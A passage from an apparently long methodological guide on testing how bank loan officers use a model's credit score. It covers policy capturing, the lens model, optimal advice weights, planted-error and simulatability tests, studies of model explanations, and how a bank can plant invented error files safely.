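Psychologists call this policy capturing, because the coefficients describe the officer's policy. The crossed design makes it possible. In the first example of that design, where the record has an effect of 8 points and the score an effect of 6, b averages 4 and c averages 0.5. That average c could mean that every officer gives the score moderate weight, or that half give it a weight of 1 and the others ignore it. The individual regressions can distinguish these cases if each officer judges enough files. Suppose an officer judges 32 files, half with each score, and the ratings vary around the officer's own rule with a standard deviation of 6. The estimated effect of the score has a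 standard error of 6 × √(1/16 + 1/16) ≈ 2.1 points, which is small enough to detect a 6-point effect in one officer but not a 2-point effect.

#### The lens model equation

If the tester knows the outcomes as well, the equation from Hammond's group breaks down the accuracy of a person's judgments. It uses two regressions on the same facts, one predicting the outcome and the other predicting the person's judgments:

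rₐ = G × Rₑ × Rₛ + C × √[(1 − Rₑ²)(1 − Rₛ²)].

- rₐ, achievement, is the correlation between judgments and outcomes.
- Rₑ, predictability, is the correlation between the outcomes and the first regression's predictions of them.
- Rₛ, consistency, is the correlation between the judgments and the second regression's predictions of them.
- G, matching, is the correlation between the two sets of predictions, and is high when the person weights the facts much as the outcome does.
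- C is the correlation between what the two regressions leave unexplained, for instance because the person uses a fact that the analyst omitted.

Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, collected these statistics for 259 tasks from 78 papers. Achievement averaged 0.55, with matching at 0.81, consistency at 0.80, predictability at 0.79 and C at 0.05. Matching, consistency and predictability were each fairly high, but achievement depends on their product, which is only 0.51. Replacing people with regressions fitted to their own judgments, which apply the same weights without lapses, would have raised average achievement to 0.64. Matching was 0.88 for tasks with two or three cues and 0.71 for tasks with more cues, which most loan files have.

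A tester who lacks outcomes can use the model's score instead. G then measures how closely an officer's weights resemble the model's. An increase in G when the officer is shown the score would be evidence that the model influences the officer. A high G alone is not enough to show this, because an experienced officer may have reached similar weights without the model. The invented model's interaction between debts and missed payments would appear in C, since neither regression includes it.

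Correlations ignore the size of errors. An officer whose estimates are always 20 points too high has the same rₐ as one whose estimates are right on average. Hall and Oppenheimer (2015) use absolute differences instead in *Error Parsing*. They asked 109 people to predict baseball results and used-car prices from two cues and again from three. With the third cue, people's predictions were further from their own regression line, by 2.61 runs instead of 0.66 for baseball and by $3,217 instead of $1,530 for cars. Karelaia and Hogarth, who measured consistency by correlation, found no relation between it and the number of cues. A displayed score is an additional cue, so it could plausibly make officers less consistent. Whether a test finds this effect may depend on the measure, so a careful tester would report both correlations and absolute differences.

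#### Raw and standardised weights

Statistical software often reports standardised weights, which express everything in standard deviations:

standardised weight = raw weight × (standard deviation of the fact / standard deviation of the ratings).

Standardized weights make facts with different units look comparable, but they depend on which cases the tester chooses. For example, an officer might have raw weights of 4 per missed payment and 0.5 per point of score, with no noise. Half of the files show a score of 32 and half show 44, independently of the record.

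| Missed payments in the files | Raw weights (payments, score) | Standardised weights (payments, score) |
|---|---|---|
| One or three | 4, 0.5 | 0.80, 0.60 |
| One or two | 4, 0.5 | 0.55, 0.83 |

Missed payments seem to matter more than the score in the first set of files and less in the second, though the officer applied the same rule to both. *Measuring the importance of cues in policy capturing* (1982) had 14 people judge cases under three patterns of correlation between the cues. The standardised weights changed significantly between patterns, but the raw weights did not. With 14 people, the lack of a significant change in the raw weights is weak evidence on its own, but it agrees with the algebra. Raw weights still can't be ranked directly, because a missed payment and a point of score are different units. It is clearer to state the effect of a specified change, such as 8 points for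 two missed payments and 6 for the difference between scores of 32 and 44.

### A small response or an inconsistent officer

By repeating some files unchanged, the tester can estimate how much of the difference within a matched pair could be noise. Suppose the differences between an officer's two ratings of the same file have a standard deviation of 5 points. A 4-point difference in one matched pair could then easily be noise. But an average difference of 4 points across 16 different pairs has a standard error of 5/√16 = 1.25 points, so noise is unlikely to explain it.

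For choices, the direction of the reversals matters more than their number. The net effect of more missed payments is the share of pairs that go from approval to refusal minus the share that go the other way, since noise alone should push decisions both ways about equally if the order is random. Suppose officers reverse 15% of their decisions on repeated files and 24% on matched pairs. The difference between these rates is not the effect of missed payments, because a real response can both add reversals and prevent some that noise would have caused.

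Rosbach and colleagues' study of pathology experts shows why repeating cases is valuable. In about 7% of cases, an expert who had been right alone gave a wrong answer after seeing a wrong AI prediction, which the researchers call automation bias. But the experts judged each image alone only once, so the study can't show how often they would have switched from a right answer to a wrong one without the AI.

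### How much an officer ought to respond

A weight of 0.5 is neither high nor low until the tester has something to compare it with. Rosbach and colleagues mention a common benchmark, that people should generally go halfway towards well-intentioned advice that is independent of their own estimate. Strictly, this also requires the two estimates to be equally accurate. If both are right on average, with errors of standard deviation sᵤ for the officer and sₘ for the model, and ρ is the correlation between the errors, the weight on the model that minimises the expected squared error is

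w = (sᵤ² − ρsᵤsₘ) / (sᵤ² + sₘ² − 2ρsᵤsₘ).

If the officer and the model are equally accurate, the weight on the model's score is 0.5. If the officer's errors are twice as large, say 12 points against 6, and independent of the model's, the weight rises to 144/(144 + 36) = 0.8. If errors of those sizes instead have a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because the same facts skew both estimates in similar ways, it rises to 1. The officer's estimate then adds no information, and the officer should adopt the score.

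For a decision, the costs of the two errors matter too. Suppose 10% of applicants default, and the model gives a score of 40 or more to 60% of those who will default and 20% of those who will repay. For an applicant with a score of 44, Bayes' rule gives a probability of default of

(0.10 × 0.60) / (0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.20) = 0.06/0.24 = 25%.

If a default costs the bank five times as much as turning away a good customer, the officer should refuse whenever the probability of default exceeds 1/(1 + 5), about 17%. On the score alone, the officer should refuse.

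Suppose the officer has also met the applicant and the interview went well, which happens with 40% of those who will default and 80% of those who will repay. The odds of default halve from 1:3 to 1:6, and the probability falls to 14%. The officer should approve despite the high score, and a tester would be wrong to count this as failing to use the model. If a default cost ten times as much as a lost customer, the cutoff would be 9% and the officer should refuse. This calculation assumes that the interview and the score are independent among people who will repay, and among those who will default. That may not hold if the interview went well because the applicant explained the missed payments that had raised the score.

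#### Splitting the loss

Guo and colleagues turn this reasoning into a general framework. They compare a person's results with those of an ideal decision-maker who knows how often the person and the AI are right in each kind of case, and who chooses between their two recommendations. The comparison uses four quantities:

- The baseline is the better of two blanket policies, always following the AI or always following the person's own judgment.
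- The benchmark is what the ideal decision-maker would earn by choosing case by case.
- The mis-reliant benchmark is what the ideal decision-maker would earn if forced to follow the AI as often as the person actually did.
- Behavioural performance is what the person earned.

Suppose the officers and the model disagreed on 100 real past loans, and each correct decision earns one point. The model is right for 80% of the 50 salaried applicants and 30% of the 50 self-employed applicants. Always following the model earns 40 + 15 = 55 points and always following the officers earns 45, so the baseline is 55. The ideal decision-maker follows the model for salaried applicants and the officers for self-employed applicants, which earns 40 + 35 = 75 points.

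The officers followed the model in 60 cases, 30 from each group, and were no better than chance at picking which ones within a group. They earned 28 + 23 = 51 points. An ideal decision-maker who also had to follow the model 60 times would have chosen all 50 salaried applicants and 10 of the others, earning 40 + 31 = 71. Guo and colleagues divide each loss by the distance between the benchmark and the baseline, here 20 points:

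- reliance loss = (75 − 71)/20 = 0.2
- discrimination loss = (71 − 51)/20 = 1.0

The officers relied on the model slightly too often, but most of the loss came from following it on the wrong files. They need to know that the model is weak on the self-employed, and telling them just to trust it less would hardly help.

Measuring the points lost shows how much a departure from the "correct" rate of reliance matters, which comparing reliance rates alone does not. If the officers and the model were equally poor at every kind of case, the officers would score the same however often they relied on the model, so even a large departure would lose them no points.

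Guo and colleagues found a similar pattern when they reanalysed an experiment by Gagan Bansal and others, in which people answered questions from a law school admission test with an AI's help. Participants followed the AI more often than the ideal decision-maker would have, as the original study had suggested, but this reduced their performance very little. Nearly all of the loss in performance came from poor discrimination. In another experiment, on detecting fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little from consulting them. The experiment was therefore badly suited to testing whether people and the AI complement each other.

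The benchmark can be too demanding. In many experiments almost every case is unique, so the data cannot show how often the AI is right in cases of that kind. In their main estimates, Guo and colleagues assume that the ideal decision-maker already knows who was right in each observed case. No real person could know this, so the assumption inflates the benchmark. They also checked their conclusions with a more cautious version that groups similar cases. For invented loan files, the tester has to take a benchmark from past loans.

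### Four patterns

Ratings from a crossed set of files fall into four broad patterns, and each has several possible explanations.

| The ratings follow | Possible explanations | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| The record and the score | Officers think the model underweights missed payments | Ask how many points they think the model adds for each |
| | Officers count missed payments twice | Tell some officers that the score already includes them |
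| | Some officers use only the record and others only the score | Estimate weights for each officer |
| The score only | Officers leave the record to the model | Vary the letter, which the model never receives |
| | Officers do not read the file | Ask afterwards what it contained |
| | Officers think the bank expects obedience | Collect answers anonymously |
| The record only | Officers doubt the model | Ask how accurate they think it is, then show its track record |
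| | Officers recognise substituted scores | Use genuine scores from two models |
| | Officers overlook the score | Ask them to recall it |
| Neither | Other facts settle the case | Use borderline files |
| | Opposite responses cancel out | Estimate weights for each officer |
| | Officers answer carelessly | Check their consistency on repeated files |

The letter is particularly useful for identifying officers who follow only the score, because it can't affect their ratings. An officer who trusts the model to deal with missed payments still has a reason to read a letter that the model hasn't seen, so the letter should affect that officer's ratings.

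Telling officers what the score includes can help expose double counting. If the effect of the record falls from 8 points to 3 after the explanation, officers had probably been counting the missed payments twice. If it stays at 8, they may still be counting them twice, or they may have good reason to think the model is too lenient.

### When nothing seems to change

Officers may have missed the change. A manipulation check is a question about what they saw, such as whether the score was above or below 40. Tsuchiya and Baba built one into the task by letting participants make their final decision only after they had selected the features the AI had highlighted. This makes people read the advice, but it also makes the experiment less like work, where nobody tests officers on the score. Asking at the end of the session, or asking a separate group, avoids drawing officers' attention to the score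 while they decide. The tester should be wary of dropping everyone who fails the check. A score of 44 may be more memorable than one of 32, in which case the officers left in the two groups would no longer be comparable.

The officers may have noticed the change even though it wasn't enough to alter their decision, as with the officer who refuses only at 50 or more. Ratings can still show the response. In Guo and colleagues' reanalysis of an experiment on predicting rearrest, people performed better when they gave probabilities than when they gave binary answers, which is another reason to collect ratings.

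A weak response can also be reasonable. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), participants judged from photographs how likely each person was to be over 21, with recommendations from an AI. The estimated weight they put on the AI was about 0.03 lower for every 10 points of confidence they had in their own judgment, and about 0.03 higher for every 10 percentage points of accuracy they attributed to the AI. Both relationships are in the direction a rational benchmark would predict, although the participants' beliefs could be mistaken. The tester can compare what the loan officers believe about the model with its actual record. If the officers respond more after seeing a good record, they were probably discounting the score because they had underestimated the model.

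Opposite responses that cancel out in the average will still widen the spread of the individual estimates. If each officer rates 32 files and each estimate has a standard error of 2.1, the estimates for officers who all ignore the score should have a standard deviation of about 2.1. If half of the officers raised their ratings by 6 points in response to the higher score and the others lowered theirs by 6, the standard deviation would be √(6² + 2.1²) ≈ 6.4.

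The remaining possibility is that the test had too little data to detect an effect. A result that is not statistically significant does not show that the effect is zero, so the tester should report the range of effects consistent with the data. Suppose the score raises ratings by an estimated 1 point on average, with a standard error of 1.5. The 95% confidence interval runs from −1.9 to 3.9, so the test has not ruled out an effect of 3 points, which may be large enough to matter to the bank.

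An equivalence test checks whether the effect is small enough to disregard. The tester chooses the smallest effect that would matter, here 3 points in either direction, and runs two one-sided tests, one for whether the effect is above −3 and one for whether it is below 3. At the 5% level, both succeed when the 90% confidence interval lies between −3 and 3. Here the interval runs from −1.5 to 3.5, so the equivalence test fails. With four times as many ratings and the same estimate, the standard error would be 0.75 and the interval would run from −0.2 to 2.2. The tester could then say that any average effect of the score is smaller than 3 points. The tester has to fix the limit before the data come in, because otherwise they could pick one that the interval satisfies.

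Benk and Miller's experiment shows how easy it is to read too much into a null result. One group explored the evidence with an AI tool that made no recommendation. Their threshold was 0.09 lower than that of people without AI, but the difference was not significant, and Benk and Miller conclude that this design maintains people's usual standard of evidence. The standard error was 0.06, however, so the 95% interval runs from about −0.21 to 0.03. This interval includes both zero and −0.19, the shift that Benk and Miller found among people who received a plain recommendation and that they called a hidden bias.

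## Testing whether people can predict the model and notice its errors

An officer whose ratings follow the score may understand how the model produces it, or may accept whatever score is shown. Two further tests help distinguish these cases. In a prediction test, the tester shows the officer a file with its score, changes one fact and asks what score the model will now give. In a planted-error test, the tester shows the officer an output that the tester knows is wrong and records whether the officer corrects for it.

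Suppose an officer has seen the base applicant, who has one missed payment and a score of 32, and must predict the score with three missed payments. The invented model gives 44. If the officer says 38, the simulation error is 6 points, the distance between the guess and the model's output. The test is harder when the applicant's debts are 50% of income. The same change then raises the score from 45 to 67, but an officer who has learned only that a missed payment adds 6 points will predict 57.

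Suppose a planted error drops a zero, so the model receives debts of 5% for an applicant whose file shows 50%. With three missed payments and three years in the job, the applicant scores 34 instead of 67. An officer who approves the loan because the score is below 40 has missed the error. An output can also be wrong when every input is right. If the explanatory letter mentions a bankruptcy that the model never receives, a score of 32 can be calculated correctly and still be a bad prediction. An officer who knows the model is better placed to catch the dropped zero, but needs to know about lending to catch the bankruptcy.

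Neither test can replace the other. An officer who has memorised the formula could predict every score and still approve the applicant with the dropped zero, while one who has no idea how the model works might refuse that applicant at a glance because the file looks bad whatever the score.

### Four experiments with apartment prices

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested both abilities in four preregistered experiments with 3,800 American online workers. Participants estimated the sale prices of apartments on the Upper West Side of New York with a model's help. They saw eight facts about each apartment, such as its floor area and its distance from the subway, and a price that the simpler of two models computed as

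price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000.

The other model kept these coefficients and added adjustments for the remaining six facts. When rounded to the nearest $100,000, the two models' prices were the same for every apartment but one. The researchers randomly assigned people to the two-feature or the eight-feature model, and either showed or hid the coefficients. Because the predictions were almost all the same, the researchers could attribute differences between these four groups to how the model was presented. In the first two experiments, a fifth group worked without a model.

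In Experiment 1, participants practised on ten apartments and learned what each had sold for. For each of twelve more, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and gave their own estimate, without learning the sale price. The last two apartments contained the planted errors, which relied on the large sum the model adds for each bathroom. One was a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms. It had sold for $649,000, but the two-feature model priced it at $1.19 million. The researchers made up the other, with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet, and both models priced it at about $1.5 million. These two always came last because people may trust a model less after seeing it make a mistake.

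The experiments differed in a few respects:

| Experiment | Participants | What was new | Estimates for the invented apartment when people saw the coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | – | Closer to the inflated price (p = 0.003) |
| 2 | 750 | Prices divided by ten | Closer to the inflated price (p < 0.001) |
| 3 | 1,000 | Own estimate before meeting the model | No detectable difference (p = 0.85) |
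| 4 | 800 | Half of the participants saw a warning | Closer without the warning (p < 0.001), no detectable difference with it (p = 0.996) |

In both experiments that asked for predictions, people who saw the coefficients of the two-feature model predicted its output better than the other groups did. But they did not follow it more closely. On ordinary apartments, their estimates were about as far from the model's prices as those of people who had the eight-feature model with its coefficients hidden. Following the model more closely would have improved their estimates, because it was more accurate on average than the people using it.

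That comparison changed both the number of features and the visibility of the coefficients. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues estimate the two effects separately in an appendix. In Experiment 1, showing the coefficients moved people's estimates away from the model's prices (p = 0.016), while having only two features seemed to move them closer, though not significantly (p = 0.14). In Experiment 3, showing the coefficients significantly affected the weight of advice (p = 0.001), this time apparently moving people towards the model. The headline result is therefore correct for the two groups the researchers had planned to compare, but it doesn't mean that showing the coefficients had no effect on how people used the model.

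#### The apartment with three bathrooms

In Experiments 1 and 2, people who saw the model's coefficients corrected its inflated price for a one-bedroom, three-bathroom apartment less than people who did not see them. One might expect the reverse, since anyone who reads that a bathroom adds $350,000 can see why the apartment costs so much. An invented apartment has no true price, but people without a model gave lower estimates than people with one, which supports the view that the model's $1.5 million was too high.

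The evidence from the real apartment with two bathrooms is less clear. In Experiment 1, the groups did not differ significantly in how far they strayed from the model's price, yet people who saw the coefficients made larger errors relative to the sale price (p < 0.001). These results are hard to reconcile, because when an estimate lies between the two prices, each extra dollar of error relative to the sale price brings it a dollar closer to the model's price. The comparison between people with and without a model is easier to interpret. Those with a model did better on ordinary apartments and worse on this one.

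Experiment 2 used prices closer to the American median, in case New York prices had confused people, and gave much the same results. In an unplanned analysis, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that in both experiments, people who saw all eight coefficients were the worst at predicting the model's output, strayed furthest from it and made the largest errors on ordinary apartments. The researchers suspect that too many numbers distracted people from the apartments.

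In Experiment 3, participants estimated all twelve prices before they learned that a model existed, then revised their estimates after seeing its predictions. The disadvantage of visible coefficients disappeared. Participants had first looked at the three bathrooms with nothing else on the screen to distract them, and they saw their own earlier estimate when they revised it. Participants in the first two experiments had instead seen their guess of the model's price. Those who could predict the model well would have guessed high, and that guess may have raised their final estimate.

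Experiment 4 helps to separate these explanations. Participants did not have to guess the model's price, so such a guess could not influence their own estimates, yet those who saw the coefficients still corrected the model less. Half of the participants saw a red message above the unusual apartments that pointed out the odd combination of bedrooms and bathrooms and asked them to take it into account. The message moved estimates away from the model's prices, and the difference between participants who saw the coefficients and those who did not was no longer detectable. The same was true of a second invented apartment, with three bathrooms in only 350 square feet, although the evidence there was weaker (p = 0.10).

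The warning experiment fits the idea that people had overlooked the layout, but the message also included instructions on what to do about it. It appeared only where the model was wrong. Showing it for some ordinary apartments too would have shown whether people were judging the layout or just moving away from the model whenever they saw a red prompt to look again. A real warning system would also raise false alarms and miss some errors.

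Asking loan officers for their own rating before they see the model's score may help them notice its mistakes, and Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest presenting models this way. But if the bank normally shows the score first, a test that asks for a rating first could make its officers look more vigilant than they are at work.

In a pilot of Experiment 3, participants estimated one apartment's price, saw the model's price for it, revised their estimate and moved on to the next. People who saw the model's two coefficients soon gave first estimates closer to the model's, before they had seen its price for that apartment. They had probably picked up the formula. A loan officer who has used a model for years may also have picked up its formula, in which case a low weight of advice would understate how much the model has shaped the officer's judgment.

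### Predicting the output for an edited case

Counterfactual simulatability is a person's ability to predict the model's output for an edited version of a case. Researchers often use it to judge explanations. A participant sees a case with the model's output and predicts the output for an edited version. The participant then reads an explanation of the original output and predicts again. If accuracy rises, the explanation has supposedly taught the participant something about the model.

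High accuracy alone is weak evidence that an officer understands how the model responds to its inputs. If only three in ten edits change the model's recommendation, an officer who always predicts "same as before" will be right 70% of the time. An officer who reports their own view of each applicant will also do well if the model is usually right.

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, first measured how accurately participants predicted the model without explanations, as a baseline. They balanced the cases on which the model was right and wrong, so participants could not succeed by giving the true answer. They also required a prediction for every case, because letting people skip the difficult ones would favour explanations that apply to very few cases.

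The participants were 32 undergraduates with some training in computer science or statistics, who predicted how neural networks would classify film reviews and people's incomes. In each test, a student saw one of five kinds of explanation, and ten students took a second test with a different kind. One kind, LIME, lists the facts that mattered most and their estimated weights. Another, the prototype method, shows the most similar known example. For edited cases, students were right 63% of the time before they saw explanations. The prototype explanations raised this by 9.5 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 1 to 18. The other four kinds raised it by 2.5 to 7.4 points, but none of these gains was statistically significant.

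Hase and Bansal made ten comparisons of this type, because they also tested predictions for new, unedited cases. If no explanation worked and the comparisons were independent, at least one of the ten would have a p-value as low as the prototype result's (0.032) more than a quarter of the time. The study is more useful for its design than for its ranking of methods. It also gives a reason not to rely on officers' opinions of an explanation, since students' ratings did not seem to predict how much the explanations helped.

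A loan test that copies this design should include some officers who predict twice without any explanation. People may improve simply because they have had longer to think about the case, and this group would show how much they improve for that reason.

### Explanations that language models write

Language models can explain their answers in readable prose, but the explanation may not describe how they reached the answer. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) give an example in which GPT-4 answered that it is hard to get a bacon, lettuce and tomato sandwich in Casablanca, and explained that people in Morocco seldom eat pork. A reader would expect it to answer that pork belly is hard to find there too, but when asked, it answered that it is not.

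They measured how often such expectations hold. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the two models whose explanations were under test, also wrote edited questions related to each explanation, and people judged which answer, if any, the explanation implied. Precision is the share of these implied answers that matched what the model went on to say:

precision = matching answers / edited questions for which the explanation implies an answer.

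On yes-or-no questions that require several facts, precision was about 77% for GPT-3.5 and 81% to 84% for GPT-4 when human annotators made the predictions. In a second task, the models chose the better of two replies to a user, and precision was 85% to 93%. For that task, the researchers had GPT-4 make the predictions instead of people, because it agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other, though that agreement was low.

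To check that the measure could detect bad explanations, Chen and colleagues had the models explain answers they had not chosen. Precision fell from 83% to 38%. How plausible people found an explanation had almost no correlation with its precision (0.01). A loan officer who finds the model's reasons convincing may therefore be no better at predicting its next recommendation than one who does not.

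These precision figures are not directly comparable with the students' accuracy. Chen and colleagues took no measurement without explanations, and they left out the edited questions for which an explanation implied no answer, about four in ten in the yes-or-no task. Precision describes the explanation and doesn't show how well a person who had to predict every case would do.

#### Small gains for people, large gains for their substitutes

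In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) ran the before-and-after test with 28 volunteers on the same kind of yes-or-no question. Each trial showed a question, GPT-4's answer and an edited question, first without and then with GPT-4's explanation. With the explanation, accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, and confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

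The gain in accuracy amounts to about 14 more right answers in 700, which could well be chance. Hong and Roth write that explanations "consistently improve simulation accuracy" for people as well as for language models, but their own results for people, based on 100 questions for each kind of edit, are less consistent:

| How the question changed | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation |
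|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 wrote a related question | 56% | 54% |
| GPT-4 wrote a related question | 46% | 47% |
| Llama 3.3 wrote a related question | 58% | 58% |
| A premise was reversed | 36% | 40% |
| A supporting fact was added | 76% | 82% |
| The key term was replaced by a similar one | 76% | 80% |
| A quantifier changed, such as "all" to "some" | 82% | 84% |

The kind of edit mattered far more than the explanation. When the edited question was close to the original, participants often predicted correctly by assuming the answer would stay the same. When the edit reversed a premise, they did worse than chance. Their written comments suggest that explanations helped when they contained a rule that also applied to the new question. Sometimes a persuasive but irrelevant detail led a participant to abandon a correct prediction. A loan tester should therefore report results separately for edits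 that change the model's recommendation and edits that leave it unchanged.

Hong and Roth also gave the prediction task to two language models. Explanations raised the stronger one's accuracy by about 15 percentage points and the weaker one's by about 31, compared with 2 points for people. The figures are not fully comparable, because the language models judged explanations from three models, while people judged only those from GPT-4. The language models may also have been able to decline to guess, while people had to answer. But on the cases that people judged, a language model's yes-or-no predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time. A study that used only language models would have greatly overstated how much explanations help people.

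This matters for the other 2026 studies, because they had no human participants. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026), GPT-5-mini predicted how three smaller models would answer questions about a passage of text. Giving it the reasoning that a model had written before answering raised the share of exactly correct predictions by 18 to 24 percentage points. Naming the most influential sentence raised it by 10 to 17 points, a justification written after the answer by only 3 to 4 points, and a list of the most influential words by almost nothing.

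Much of the gain from written reasoning probably came from helping GPT-5-mini understand the passage rather than the particular model. Llama's reasoning improved predictions of Llama's own answers by 24 points, but it also improved predictions of the other two models' answers by 18 points on average. The edited case was also a different question about the same passage, rather than the same question with a single factor changed. To see whether a loan officer has learned about the bank's model in particular, the tester could include applicants for whom the model's recommendation differs from the one most lenders would give.

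Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, ran a test closer to the loan example. They studied a model that forecast a household's weekly electricity use from nine numbers, and had GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 turn each forecast and its main causes into a short narrative. The same two language models then served as the readers. For each of 60 weeks, the researchers changed the three most influential inputs and asked the readers whether the forecast would rise, fall or stay about the same. The readers were right 53.3% of the time when they saw only each input's numerical contribution, and 57.9% when they also saw the narrative. The difference was not statistically significant, and the 95% interval for the odds ratio, 0.79 to 2.37, is compatible with either a harmful effect or a sizeable helpful one.

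In another task, the readers judged how large the forecast's error would be. Some received a narrative about a different week. Their average confidence was 3.90 out of 5, compared with 3.95 with the right narrative and 3.81 with none. Accuracy was similar in all three conditions. Apparently any fluent text could make the readers a little more confident.

### From prediction to detection

Lukassen and colleagues also planted errors by altering the record of past consumption so that winter weeks followed implausibly low use and summer weeks implausibly high use. They ran the forecasting model on these false inputs and asked the readers whether each forecast was reliable. The readers flagged 30% of the forecasts based on false inputs when they had no narrative and 15% when they had one. The narratives described the false inputs as if they made sense.

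The researchers conclude that narratives reduce the ability to detect unreliable forecasts. But the narratives seem to have made readers less willing to flag any forecast, without making them much worse at telling sound forecasts from unsound ones. Readers also raised fewer false alarms with a narrative, wrongly flagging 1.7% of the sound forecasts instead of 5%. In a signal detection analysis, their discrimination is about 1.1 with or without a narrative, while their threshold for flagging rises from 1.08 to 1.58 with one. The estimate is rough because it rests on only ten false alarms. The distinction matters for a remedy because a bank could tell officers who are too reluctant to object to do so more readily, but that would not help officers who cannot recognise a bad score.

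#### Clinicians with a biased model

The clearest evidence on professionals comes from medicine. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, gave 457 American hospital clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, along with chest X-rays. The clinicians judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease had caused the failure. They assessed two cases without a model, three with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased, for example to predict pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. The researchers randomly chose which clinicians also saw explanations, which highlighted the parts of the X-ray that had supposedly influenced the prediction.

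Clinicians were right 73.0% of the time without a model. The changes from that baseline were:

| | Without image explanations | With image explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The biased model did more harm than the standard model did good. Explanations could have exposed the bias by highlighting parts of the image unrelated to the lungs or heart, but they reduced the harm by only about 2 points (95% interval −2.7 to 7.2). Jabbour and colleagues therefore found no reliable protection, though they could not rule out a moderate benefit.

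Half of the model's predictions in this experiment came from the biased version, presumably far more than a hospital would tolerate. If clinicians responded the same way at other rates, the model without explanations would do more harm than good once more than about 20% of its predictions were biased (2.9/(2.9 + 11.3)). With explanations, the threshold would be about 33%. But clinicians who rarely saw a biased prediction might be less watchful, so each one could do more harm.

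This design is better than changing a few scores at random, because a real model is more likely to fail systematically for one type of patient than to make scattered errors. The loan tester could similarly build a version of the model that adds 20 points for everyone who has been in their job for less than a year. An officer who saw several such applicants might recognise the pattern.

### Planting errors at work

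A bank may want to know whether its officers catch a model's errors in their ordinary work, outside an experiment. Regulators also have an interest in this. UK data protection law provides safeguards for people affected by significant decisions made without meaningful human involvement, so an organisation that relies on human review has to be able to show that its reviewers do more than approve the model's recommendations. The UK Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces that law, suggests checking this through mystery shopping with misleading information. The term comes from retail, where a company sends people posing as customers to see how its staff treat them.

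#### Choosing the errors

The mystery applicant in a bank would be an invented file with a planted error, mixed in with the real ones. The dropped zero is a good choice because the officer has everything needed to catch it. If the score were wrong because of a fact missing from the file, the officer could catch the error only by luck. Some errors should make the score too low and others too high. If the model received debts of 80% for the base applicant, whose file shows 30%, the score would be 57 instead of 32, and an officer who trusted it would turn away a good customer. If every planted error made the score too low, officers who refuse nearly everybody would do well on the check.

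Refusing the applicant with the dropped zero doesn't prove that an officer noticed the error, since an officer who never looks at scores would refuse too. The bank can therefore show the same file with its correct score of 67 to other officers, chosen at random. If 90% of them refuse it, but only 60% refuse the version that displays 34, the error causes 30 more wrong approvals in every hundred decisions. To find out who noticed the error, the bank also needs a space on the form for reporting suspected faults, and should count those reports separately from the decisions.

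#### How many to plant

Planted errors should be rare, because officers who see them every day will start to look for them. In the apartment experiments, two of the twelve test cases had clear planted errors. A bank that copied this proportion would measure how well officers search for errors when errors are common. A share of 1% is probably closer to the conditions the bank wants to test, although the right figure depends on how often the model fails. Occasionally a real fault provides such a test, as when child-welfare workers in the United States received miscalculated risk scores.

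When few cases contain planted errors, it takes longer to estimate the detection rate precisely. If a team decides 2,000 applications a month, 1% gives 20 planted errors. If the team catches 12 of them, the estimated detection rate is 60%, with a 95% interval from about 39% to 78%. After five months at the same rate, with 60 caught out of 100, the interval would run from 50% to 69%. Most officers would have seen only a few planted errors by then, so the results give some information about the team but very little about any one officer, and they are a poor basis for disciplining anybody.

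#### Counting false alarms

A high detection rate is easy to achieve by rejecting the model's advice often. Two invented officers show why the bank also has to look at files with correct scores:

| | First officer | Second officer |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides the model when it is wrong | 70% | 60% |
| Overrides the model when it is right | 40% | 5% |
| Discrimination (d′) | 0.78 | 1.90 |
| Overrides in 1,000 files, 10 of them with errors | 403 | 56 |
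| Overrides that correct an error | 7 | 6 |

The first officer catches one more error than the second but makes almost 350 more unnecessary overrides. In real files, overriding a correct score is not always a mistake, because the officer may have information that the model lacks. The bank should therefore calculate the false alarm rate from invented files in which the score is correct and nothing in the file justifies an override. Including these files also makes it harder for officers to identify the planted errors just by noticing which applicants look invented.

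#### Stopping the decision

The bank has to intercept every planted file before the decision takes effect. Otherwise it might open an account for somebody who does not exist, or send a false refusal to a credit reference agency. Somebody outside the lending team should keep the list of planted files, and the computer system should automatically hold any decision on them. The bank must also remove the files from its lending statistics and from any data it uses to retrain the model, which would otherwise learn the errors the bank invented.

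Altering a real applicant's score is much riskier. If the hold failed, that person could lose a loan or take on one they cannot repay, and even if it worked, the check would delay their application. Invented files avoid most of this harm, though they still take time that officers could spend on real customers.

Officers should know that the bank runs such checks, but not which files it has planted. Knowing about the checks may make them more careful, so the measured detection rate may be higher than it would be without them. The rate should still apply to real applications as long as the checks continue. After each round, the bank should show officers the errors they missed and ask those who noticed an error but followed the score anyway why they did so. An officer might say that an override needs a manager's signature, or that the team has a target of twenty files an hour. Training this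 officer to spot more errors would not help until the bank made it easier to act on them.

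## Testing whether a model changes the weight people give to other facts

Even an officer who understands the model and catches its errors may read the rest of a file differently because a score appears at the top. The invented model doesn't use the letter explaining the missed payments, but an officer who sees a score may feel that the matter is already settled and skim the letter. To test for this, the tester varies the letter in two arms, one with the score and one without, and compares the letter's effect in each.

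### The difference between two differences

Suppose officers refuse these shares of a set of borderline applications:

| | No letter | Letter | Effect of the letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| No score | 50% | 35% | −15 points |
| Score displayed | 48% | 43% | −5 points |

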